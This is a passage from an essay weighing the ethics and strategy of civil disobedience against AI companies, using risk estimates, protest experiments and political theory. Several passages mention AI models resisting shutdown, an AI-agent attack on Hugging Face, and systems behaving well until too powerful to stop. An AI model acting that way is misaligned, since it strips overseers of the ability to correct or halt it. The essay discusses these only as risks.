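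The word "eventually" matters because risk can add up over time. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction in every decade, the total chance would pass 99 per cent after about 440 years. A protester could therefore say 99 per cent and Hinton 10 per cent while agreeing about the next ten years. The 99 per cent figure also depends on the risk never falling. One commenter pointed out that a semiconductor factory has failures all the time, but they don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and fix them. If the 10 per cent risk halved with each decade as engineers learned, the total would level off at about 19 per cent, which is still a dreadful risk but a different claim. The organiser answered that control has fundamental limits, and that critics should find a fault in his premises instead of dismissing a conclusion that sounds extreme. That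 was a fair request, but he had published the conclusion first, and most people will never read the premises.

Even people who wanted AI development to stop criticised the announcement. One wanted Stop AI to drop the figure, because its natural allies in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it. Others thought the announcement read like the work of cranks. The organiser called asking people for their probability of doom a "lousy epistemic process". A group that overstates its evidence honestly can still fail its epistemic burden, because the people it blocks are relying on it to have checked.

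### The comparison with climate change

Climate protesters can rely on much firmer science. Physicists showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and instruments have recorded its rising concentration in the air since 1958. Thermometers show the warming, and scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing it. A climate protester can therefore take three of the four beliefs largely from published research, namely that the danger is real, that it has begun, and that an oil company adds a calculable amount to it.

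AI protesters can point to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and to rising scores on tests of AI capabilities, but no scientist has measured a link between either and human extinction. AI researchers also disagree about whether development should slow down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent said a slower pace would make them most optimistic, and 34 per cent said a faster one would.

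However, some climate protesters claim more than the science supports. Scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but not that billions of people will soon die or that civilisation will collapse. A protester who blocks a road because she expects collapse is relying on a disputed forecast too. She also can't infer from the scientific agreement about warming that her roadblock will reduce it.

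### Is a disputed risk already a wrong?

Disagreement among experts weakens the claim that AI companies are going to kill everyone. But a protester may be claiming only that the companies are risking people's lives, and disagreement weakens that claim much less. Suppose half the engineers who inspect a bridge say it has at least a one in ten chance of collapsing. Even if the other half disagree, the mayor should close it, or at least warn drivers, until she knows more.

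IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Some people outside the protest movement also think the risk is too large. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of American national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI.

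One problem with the comparison is that engineers have inspected the bridge, whereas AI researchers are mostly guessing about systems nobody has built. Another is that almost every new technology frightens somebody. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, critics sued because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If imposing a disputed risk were always wrong, one person's fear would be enough to make any experiment wrong.

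But the collider's physicists could point out that cosmic rays have hit the Earth with more energy than the collider produces for billions of years without destroying it. AI companies have no comparable evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and many specialists in the field fear it. So exposing people to a disputed risk plausibly wrongs them when a substantial share of specialists take the risk seriously, the people creating it can't answer those specialists with evidence, and no accountable body has agreed to it. AI development seems to meet those conditions.

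Even a good complaint of this kind doesn't show whether a particular blockade will help. People who have been wronged by being exposed to a danger can still respond in ways that make it worse.

### Do the companies' warnings shift the burden of proof?

Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models might resist being shut down, and that it might develop them too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them properly. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. The prospectus's risk section fills 93 of its 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in the section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent.

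The State of AI, a website, argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more weight than anything the company said before. For years Anthropic could use talk of danger to present itself as the responsible laboratory. In the prospectus, it is telling potential investors what management thinks could go wrong, and it can be liable for what it says.

But that liability also gives lawyers a reason to list every possible risk, because investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A painkiller leaflet may mention fatal reactions, and people don't read that as an admission that the drug is killing its users. The word "could" in the prospectus also doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

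The warnings still change what each side has to prove. A company that says its product might end humanity owes the public, including people who will never own its shares, an explanation of why it thinks the risk is worth taking. Anthropic's founders began to give one when they told investors that the company exists largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Some of OpenAI's leaders have gone further. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules that might slow every company down.

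The companies also hold much of the evidence, because they run the tests on unreleased systems and decide how much to publish. A company that keeps its results private can't fairly demand proof that only those results could supply. This is a reason to excuse gaps in protesters' knowledge of the danger and the company's part in it. It doesn't excuse ignorance about what a blockade achieves, because protesters can study that for themselves.

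### When twenty groups decide alone

Even careful groups face what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, the danger that one mistaken group will act while the others hold back. Suppose twenty groups independently consider the same blockade, which would in fact harm the campaign against AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it would help. The chance that all twenty judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of twenty, or about 12 per cent, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one group goes ahead. Newspapers will probably describe the blockade as the work of "AI protesters" in general.

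The groups can improve these odds by consulting each other. If a blockade needed the support of at least three of the twenty, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 32 per cent. If it needed ten, the chance would be below one in 100,000.

Those figures assume the groups make their mistakes independently. If all twenty get their ideas from the same few websites, they may all be wrong together, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. A protester should therefore consult people who fear AI as much as she does but think differently about tactics. Someone from PauseAI or a trade union might notice a problem her friends would miss.

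Demanding unanimity would be a mistake too. Suppose the blockade would do good, and each of 20 groups independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it would do harm. If every group had a veto, the chance that at least one would stop a useful protest would be 88 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors recognise this risk, and they don't conclude that everyone should always wait for everyone else.

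### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some arguments from high stakes would justify absurd actions. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion people. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousand lives, so a simple calculation favors handing over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people conclude that the calculation contains a mistake. One problem is that a second stranger could threaten to kill the same trillion people if you do hand it over, and you would have no better reason to ignore him than the first.

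Critics sometimes say that people who fear AI are falling for Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss is used to justify a demand. The objection fails if the danger is anywhere near 10 per cent, since people buy insurance against much less likely disasters. It is much stronger against the belief that blocking a door for an hour will prevent extinction. The chance of that is tiny, and high stakes magnify the harm of a protest that backfires as much as the good of one that works. Jecker and colleagues warn that people can use theories about maximising the good to defend unethical means.

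### More evidence for costlier acts

A workable standard should depend less on how terrible the feared disaster is and more on what the protest does to other people. The more an act burdens others, and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger and more widely accepted the evidence for it must be. A mistaken protester has done little wrong if her protest barely burdened anyone, and if she can undo what she did, she can correct the mistake when she learns more. But when other people have to bear the burden, they are entitled to evidence that persuades someone besides her and her friends.

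| What the protester does | What others lose if she is wrong | What she needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Marches lawfully | Very little | An honest attempt to check her belief |
| Sits at a door for an hour, openly, with the exits clear | Some time and convenience | A danger that many specialists take seriously, and a reason to choose this company |
| Blockades the company every day for weeks | Wages, work and perhaps public sympathy for the cause | Good evidence also that the danger is near and the blockade reduces it, which convinces people outside her group |
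| Destroys equipment | Services that strangers depend on, some of which nobody can restore | Evidence for all four beliefs about as strong as the evidence that people are warming the planet, checked by people with no stake in the cause |

The table leaves out injuring people because no amount of evidence about AI would justify a private campaigner in doing so. For the acts it lists, a protester with enough evidence would still need to show that lawful means had failed and that the harm was proportionate.

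AI protesters have enough evidence to justify a march, and enough for a short sit-in if they present it as a protest against a gamble people haven't consented to. They don't have enough for a blockade that lasts for weeks, mainly because so few people outside the blockading groups think it would reduce the danger. They have far from enough to justify destroying equipment.

A protester could object that this standard protects whoever is already causing harm. The first doctors who warned about asbestos were in a minority, and workers died before others accepted the warning. The standard does have this drawback, but reduces it by allowing a minority to use minor, reversible protest early, when it most needs attention. If superintelligence is two years away, however, agreement may build too slowly. A protester who argues this would need good evidence for the two-year estimate, because otherwise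 anyone could escape the standard by announcing a deadline.

She can also apply the same standard to the companies. Building a superintelligence that nobody can control would be the most harmful and least reversible act in the dispute, so a company should need the strongest and most widely shared evidence that its system is safe. No company has that evidence, which is a very strong argument for stopping the companies by law. But it doesn't lower the standard for protesters, because their actions can also harm people who aren't building superintelligence, such as a cleaner they lock out.

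### What would change the picture

Both sides can say now which findings should change their views, and a protester who can't name any should be wary of her own certainty. The case against the companies would be weaker if independent evaluators with full access tested new systems for several years and found that they stayed within their limits, or if researchers developed a reliable way to determine a system's aims. It would also be weaker if AI systems got steadily better at routine research but stopped making their successors more capable.

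Sceptics should become more worried if a system evaded shutdown for weeks outside a test, or if a company let AI design its next model and outside experts couldn't determine the new model's goals. The case that a company adds to the risk would be stronger if it released a system after finding a serious danger in its own tests. If most specialists raised their risk estimates after studying the strongest arguments on both sides, that would be better evidence than another survey of first impressions.

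None of these findings would show that a blockade works. For that, protesters would need to know whether legislators became more willing to act afterwards, whether lawful groups gained or lost members, and whether employees began to refuse dangerous work.

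## Whether last resort, proportionality and chance of success are met

Someone with good evidence that AI is dangerous still has to show that breaking the law is a sensible response. Three familiar tests for this come from just war theory, which deals with when a state may go to war. A state should fight only if peaceful means have failed or would be useless, the war won't do more harm than its aim is worth, and the state has a reasonable chance of winning. Rawls similarly wanted protesters to appeal to the majority in good faith before breaking the law, and to consider whether innocent people would be hurt. He also warned that protesters can be within their rights and still act unwisely if they only provoke harsh retaliation.

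A sit-in does far less harm than a war, so it should be easier to justify, but the details matter. Ten people might hold an hour-long sit-in at an AI company's main door, or a hundred might block every entrance to the building from early morning until evening, so that nobody can get in to work.

### Last resort

In 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, the letter didn't produce a pause but encouraged debate about regulation and safety audits. Campaigners have since marched, lobbied and gone on hunger strike, but companies can still legally try to build superintelligence.

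A protester doesn't have to have tried every lawful option herself. If her neighbours have spent ten years writing to the council about a dangerous junction, she can join their campaign without sending the same letters again. But if she relies on other people's efforts, she should also listen to what they learned. PauseAI has done much of the lawful campaigning against AI and thinks there is plenty left to try. It says it has spent only $600,000 since 2023, less than one per cent of what the industry's political network launched with. It also reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but couldn't act without public support. If the protester concludes that better-funded opponents will always beat lawful campaigners, blocking a door still won't give those campaigners more money.

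Rawls pointed out that people can always repeat a lawful appeal, so he asked only whether the majority's past behaviour gave them reason to think another would be fruitless. He thus anticipated the objection that nobody could ever pass a last-resort test because there is always one more petition to try. He also allowed that in extreme cases, such as a law banning a weak minority's religion, people needn't try lawful means first.

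Under a more practical version of the last-resort test, protesters should ask whether any lawful step has about as good a chance as civil disobedience of working in the time available. A fourth identical petition probably doesn't, but a campaign in the districts of legislators who have never heard from a worried voter might.

Some protesters think superintelligence is only two or three years away, which would leave no time for a long campaign. If they are right, they can skip steps that would take too long, such as founding a political party, but not steps that take an afternoon, such as asking a legislator for a meeting. Urgency also justifies an illegal act only if it works faster than a lawful one. If a hospital takes a year to answer complaints, a patient's family could save time by sitting in at the director's office, because the director can approve the treatment that day. The ten people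 at the AI company's door are mainly appealing to voters and legislators. Passing a law takes as long after a sit-in as after a march, so their sit-in saves time only if it gets attention sooner.

The hundred people at the other protest stop work at one company for one day. They might say that they are stopping the work themselves instead of waiting for legislators, but short timelines make that a worse plan, because they would have to repeat it almost immediately at every leading company, with far more people than they have.

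Lawful protest became more common in 2026, though the marches still draw only hundreds of people. PauseAI (2026) described its February march in London as the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Some powerful people also began to favour slower AI development. They include the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company whose door Stop AI chained, so campaigners now have a partial ally there.

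The marches may not have caused this change, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably did more. But whatever the cause, if executives and legislators are now more willing to listen, an appeal that failed in 2024 might succeed in 2027 and would be worth repeating. Protesters can fairly answer that AI executives signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and kept racing. Interviews with sympathetic executives give some reason to hope that a government will pass a binding limit, but lawful means will not have worked until one does.

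The hour-long sit-in can plausibly pass the last-resort test, because it imposes so little on anyone and several years of lawful appeals have produced no limit on superintelligence. The day-long blockade fails the test because people who want to close a workplace for a day need to have tried the more promising lawful options first, and AI campaigners have barely begun on some of them.

### Using accidents or job losses to win a ban

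One option is to build support for a ban after something goes wrong. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, discuss a version of this by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents might leave the public complacent until a fatal one occurs. They suggest it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them as warnings to win a ban on dangerous research.

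Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that campaigners are justified in making serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also think accidents are an unreliable way to bring about a ban. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could call it a fixable glitch, and after a much larger accident it might be too late to regain control. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and then there would be no warning.

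These objections are strongest against allowing accidents. A road-safety campaigner may publicise a fatal crash but may not take down a warning sign to cause one. AI campaigners can likewise use accidents that they did nothing to encourage, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety guardrails worked with every group. The argument began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future dangers. Focus groups are small, and someone who wants guardrails may not want a ban, but the finding suggests a lawful approach that campaigners have hardly used.

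Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use job losses to build opposition to frontier research. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, they expect unions and small businesses to demand an end to this research, and to coordinate across borders better than a small group of safety experts could. They argue that companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. But if people lose their jobs gradually, governments can placate them with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain.

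That reasoning leads them to suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious. It could also increase other dangers, because skilled people who lose their jobs might help build weapons, and angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders. They add that campaigners would lose credibility if people learned that they had encouraged the layoffs.

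Last resort doesn't require anyone to try that plan before blockading an AI company, because the plan would hurt far more workers than any blockade has. But campaigners can help unions resist job losses without encouraging any, and such resistance has precedents. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts how Google employees walked out over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare, and the company withdrew, which is more than any blockade of an AI company has achieved.

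The labour strategy has a serious weakness for people who fear extinction. If workers are satisfied with compensation or a veto over new software, laboratories could go on building more capable systems. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban on using AI in workplaces probably wouldn't stop research. They also concede that dangerous systems might arrive before the layoffs do, although they think this is less likely because investors want products that make money. Unions may be good allies, but campaigners would still have to persuade them to care about superintelligence as well as jobs.

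### Proportionality

The ten people at the door make staff take a short detour and use some police time. The hundred people do much more harm. If sixty cleaners, caterers and receptionists can't get to work and lose $150 each, the protesters have cost people who aren't building AI $9,000. They could raise the money to repay these workers, much as unions support their members during a strike. Repayment wouldn't make the blockade fair to workers who never agreed to it, but a group that hasn't considered repayment isn't taking proportionality seriously.

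Civil disobedience may also harm other protesters. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that politicians and journalists cited Just Stop Oil, the British climate group known for blocking roads and throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting, as a reason for tougher protest laws. In the paper's 2023 survey, only 29 per cent of people supported prison for non-violent but disruptive protest in general, but a majority in a 2024 survey welcomed harsh sentences for Just Stop Oil's activists. Support for tougher laws was already strong before the group existed, so it is not solely responsible for them. But if a blockade of AI companies led to stricter laws, those laws would also apply to people who only wanted to march.

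The largest possible harm is to people who would benefit from AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Building it therefore increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone immediately is below about 97 per cent, since even a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 more years adds up to an average of 42 years.

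Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 per cent risk of extinction. That threshold depends on the 1,400 years, and if success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put it at 33 per cent. The model also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most campaigners for a pause don't ask for it never to be built. When Bostrom accounts for the option of waiting while safety improves, and for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, he often finds that some delay is best. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He also counts only people who are already alive, so someone who cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay.

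On this view, older people gain more from speed because they have less time to wait. But in *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, finds Bostrom's conclusion "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's death figure can also be used to judge a moratorium. If superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year moratorium would result in about 62 million deaths, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Counting only lives, the moratorium would be worth having if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 should therefore support it even on this assumption, while someone who thinks the year would achieve almost nothing should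 oppose it.

Unlike a moratorium, the sit-in and the blockade are unlikely to delay superintelligence by even a day, so the protesters aren't condemning patients to death. But they can't count delay as a benefit of their protest without also counting the harm it would do.

### Eight lives for one chance in a billion

Protesters sometimes defend even a tiny contribution to safety by multiplying it by the number of people on Earth. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. Almost any protest looks proportionate by this standard, because eight lives far outweigh a month's lost wages or a broken arm.

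Like the argument for violence, the calculation leaves out the chance that the act makes extinction more likely. Suppose a blockade is equally likely to win over a senator, which lowers the risk by one in a billion, and to offend her, which raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0 lives. If the chance of offending her is 55 per cent, the expected result is a loss of 0.8 lives. Nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, so a protester can't check afterwards whether the blockade raised or lowered the risk.

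Bostrom lists several ways that campaigning for a pause could backfire. Some campaigners might become extremists, and attitudes to AI might become so polarised that legislators couldn't pass sensible rules. AI companies might unite to play down the risks and cut off the researchers who warn about them. Governments might pause too early, find that nothing happened, and refuse to pause later when it mattered. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who think a pause goes too far.

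A protester shouldn't assume that the good and bad effects cancel out, since she may have evidence about which is more likely. Someone who calmly explains her fears to an undecided legislator has probably done more good than harm. Like a hunger striker, she should also compare the protest with other uses of her time. If ten people could lower the risk by two in a billion by telephoning voters, and by one in a billion by sitting at a door, then choosing the sit-in would lead to eight more deaths on average.

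### What experiments on disruptive protest have found

Several experiments suggest that disruptive protest makes people like a movement less. The best known are the six in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), three of which had plans registered in advance. They had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants read about campaigns for animal rights, against abortion or against Donald Trump, among others. They supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly.

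In the later experiments, the researchers found that support dropped because participants thought the extreme protests were immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified less with the movement. Feinberg and his colleagues call this a dilemma because other research shows that extreme protests are good at attracting attention and putting pressure on institutions.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint about a much larger experiment, reports similar results in France. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 people a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared them with a control group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon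 tax on fossil fuel companies. This counts against the day-long blockade in particular, since it is more extreme than the sit-in.

A disruptive group may still help its more moderate allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking offices, throwing blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence, and then about a moderate group, described identically to everyone. The radical tactics cut average support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, about the climate, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 points. Radical demands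 without radical tactics made little difference.

These gains for the moderates are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how much participants' answers varied. The researchers warn that their design may make the effect more likely to appear, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. A newspaper reader might hear about a blockade and a peaceful march months apart and remember both as the work of the same extremists. The French researchers looked for the same benefit to moderates and found no evidence of it.

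Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the British public around a highly publicised campaign by Just Stop Oil. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and to support it more. Because the protest was real, this is better evidence about real life than an experiment with invented groups. But Berglund and colleagues describe the effect as very small, and without a control group it is hard to rule out other causes.

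### Attention and understanding

In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a page of notes on Feinberg's study, James Ozden describes another limitation of most experiments. Researchers have each participant read about either a mild protest or an extreme one, but in reality far more people hear about the extreme one. A blockade that annoys some readers but reaches a hundred times as many people as a march could still do more for the cause.

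British newspaper coverage gives this argument some support. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a lawful march in London at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's small disruptions got much more coverage that month.

But readers learned little about what Just Stop Oil wanted. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could give a reasonably accurate description of its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. Reporters had also become less interested in the activists' reasons. The Guardian, which has some sympathy for the cause, stated the demand clearly in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022, but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

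Just Stop Oil doesn't seem to have turned people against climate policy. Only 16 per cent of the public had a favourable view of the group, but concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports the same from three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after protests in spring 2022. Support for banning new oil and gas licences fell in mid-2023 but later recovered. The fall was mostly among Conservative voters, who were probably following their own government. Just Stop Oil ended its campaign in March 2025 and claimed victory on licences. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the campaign.

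Two other studies are more encouraging for disruptive protesters. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a study in which researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and showed people a random selection of 100. In the preliminary results, the effects on the public's environmental attitudes were mostly positive. Real articles are a fairer test than a researcher's description, although the researchers used AI to shorten the long ones. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests made people like the activists less but worry more about the climate.

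So the studies disagree about whether disruption damages a cause. They mostly agree that it damages the reputation of the people who do it.

### Would the same happen with AI?

Nylund, one of the researchers, suggests in Anthropocene Magazine that people may separate activists from their cause more easily in the climate movement than in others. This is a serious problem for AI protesters who hope to copy Just Stop Oil. In Britain, 82 per cent of people told Berglund and colleagues that climate change was an important issue. They had formed that opinion long before anyone threw soup at a painting, so they could dislike the protesters without changing their minds. Many people have never thought about superintelligence, and someone who first hears of it because strangers locked a receptionist out of work may decide that the idea is foolish.

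Moderate AI groups are also less likely than moderate climate groups to benefit from a radical wing. British people already knew Friends of the Earth and could easily tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Few people have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, and their names don't make it obvious which one blocks building entrances.

On the other hand, unsettled opinions are easier to change. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI isn't yet a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies. A protest that made people curious might therefore do more good for AI safety than it would for the climate. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, is an encouraging case. Transformer reports that the roadblocks were unpopular, but that Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to a neglected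 subject, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. However, recursive self-improvement is much harder for protesters to explain than a cold house.

*Go Mobilize* draws a closer comparison, between protests against AI and the campaigns against genetically modified food. It notes that small protests in both cases have received far more coverage than their size would suggest. European opinion on the crops changed quickly after a few alarming events. But the essay also finds that campaigners against AI have few political allies, and that AI developers care less about short-term profits than biotechnology firms did. Pressure that worked on those firms may therefore not work on AI developers.

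Recent research on AI campaigns has mostly tested messages about AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested a blockade of an AI company. The message results are discouraging for protesters who talk mainly about extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and also found that nearer problems, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, worried people more than extinction.

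A protester shouldn't hide her real reason for protesting just because another reason polls better. But if her message is already hard to get across, she has more reason to avoid a tactic that distracts from it. The hour-long sit-in has some chance of success as an appeal, provided the protesters can explain their demand in a sentence and reporters print it. The day-long blockade would probably attract more reporters, but they could cover the angry caterer instead of the demand. On present evidence, the blockade is about as likely to harm the cause as to help it. That also makes it disproportionate, because the disruption it causes is certain.

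### What evidence would settle the tests

Campaigners could make last resort easier to judge by setting their own conditions in advance. A group might announce that it will ask every member of the relevant congressional committees for a meeting, find a sponsor for a bill to pause frontier AI development, and seek support from at least three unions. It could then wait until the end of 2027. If legislators refused even to hold a hearing, the group would have much better grounds for saying that lawful appeals were fruitless. A hearing would be a reason to continue with lawful appeals.

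To assess proportionality, protesters could ask people who work in a building they disrupt what they lost, and publish the answers. The harm from delaying AI is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly extra time makes AI safer. If laboratories let outsiders test each new system repeatedly over a year and serious failures became much rarer, that would support a pause. If serious failures remained as common, a pause would look less valuable unless it lasted much longer.

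The chance of success would be the easiest to study. Researchers could show one group real news reports of the November 2026 rally outside Anthropic, a second group reports of the sit-in that followed, and a third group unrelated news. They could then ask everyone's views on a pause on AI, PauseAI and Stop AI, and repeat the questions a month later. They would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. If those who read about the sit-in were still less willing to support a pause after a month than those who read about the rally, Stop AI would have a strong reason to hold rallies instead of sit-ins.

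## Whether a private company is a proper target

The protesters who sat down at Anthropic's entrance in November 2026 broke a trespass law that they accept, to confront a company that was building AI legally. Classic accounts of civil disobedience barely cover this kind of protest. When the American writer Henry David Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax in the 1840s, he was withdrawing his support from a government that permitted slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted definition still describes a protester who aims to change laws or government policies. Rawls wrote his theory for citizens who disobey a legitimate democratic government, and said it covered other kinds of dissent only incidentally.

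Anthropic can't pass a moratorium, so protesters need a reason to target its offices rather than a legislature. One possible reason is press coverage, but Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, points out that if only publicity mattered, protesters could burden anyone. Activists who stop commuter trains over climate policy reach a huge audience, yet many people think they have burdened the wrong people. Lim argues that protesters choose the right target when they interfere with an activity that causes the injustice, and when the people engaged in it are responsible enough to have lost their claim to be left alone. The argument leaves open what difference it makes if the protest is illegal.

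By this test, a company that trains the most advanced AI systems is a proper target if that work wrongly endangers people. A Pull The Plug member interrupted a London conference held by Canva, a design-software company. Canva is a much worse target, because nobody accuses it of building superintelligence. The industry dinner with an Nvidia speaker is harder to judge. Lim thinks activists may disrupt an official's work dinner if the work done there causes the injustice, but a speech to guests is only loosely connected to selling chips.

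### Companies as private governments

The political theorist Michael Walzer defended protest against companies in his 1969 essay "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority". He saw large corporations as private governments, whose managers make rules and punish people who break them. The people under those rules never chose the managers, so a country can be democratic while many of its citizens spend their working days under something like a dictatorship. If they break the law to resist it, they challenge a private authority that the state protects, not the state itself.

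The Harvard Crimson saw the influence of an April 1969 strike at Harvard in the essay, but Walzer's main example was the General Motors sit-down strike of 1936–37. *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* (2024) explains the background. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave American workers the right to form unions and bargain collectively, but many employers defied it. Workers responded by occupying their factories, which kept employers from bringing in replacements. They held 583 sit-down strikes lasting at least a day between 1936 and 1939, and General Motors was among the companies they defeated.

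Walzer counted the General Motors strike as civil, although the strikers coerced the company and sometimes fought the police. He thought they had made a persuasive case that the company oppressed them, and they proposed a more democratic way of running the workplace. They had also run out of formal channels, kept coercion to a minimum and repeatedly offered to negotiate. Dissent's *More on Civil Disobedience* supports this wider definition.

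Anthropic doesn't give AI protesters orders, so to use the argument they would have to say that it governs them by deciding how much danger they live with. In one respect they are worse off than the strikers, because a car worker could quit, though with great hardship, while nobody can escape a risk to the whole world. But plenty of companies impose some risk on strangers, and it would be odd to call every one of them a government. The comparison is convincing only when the risk is large, people can't avoid it and no public body has set effective limits on it.

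Even then, some groups would struggle to meet Walzer's conditions. Pull The Plug wants ordinary people to have a say in how society uses AI, which resembles the strikers' demand for a say in the factory. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which leaves a company little to negotiate about.

Protest over decisions that cross borders is also hard to fit into the classic theory. *Globalization, Disobedience, and the Rule of Law* (2016) aims to broaden legal philosophers' view of civil disobedience. It discusses the Seattle protests, where trade unionists, environmentalists and indigenous people objected to job losses, threats to endangered species and the loss of traditional lands. Someone in Lagos who fears an American AI company is in a similar position, because her own government has little power over the company.

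### The lunch counters

The General Motors strikers could say they were enforcing the Wagner Act against an employer who ignored it. AI protesters have no such law on their side, so the lunch-counter sit-ins may be a closer comparison. On 1 February 1960 four Black students asked for service at a whites-only Woolworth lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. About 7,000 people, most of them students, soon held similar sit-ins in more than a hundred places. Some towns required segregation by law, but elsewhere the owners chose to refuse Black customers, and the law allowed it.

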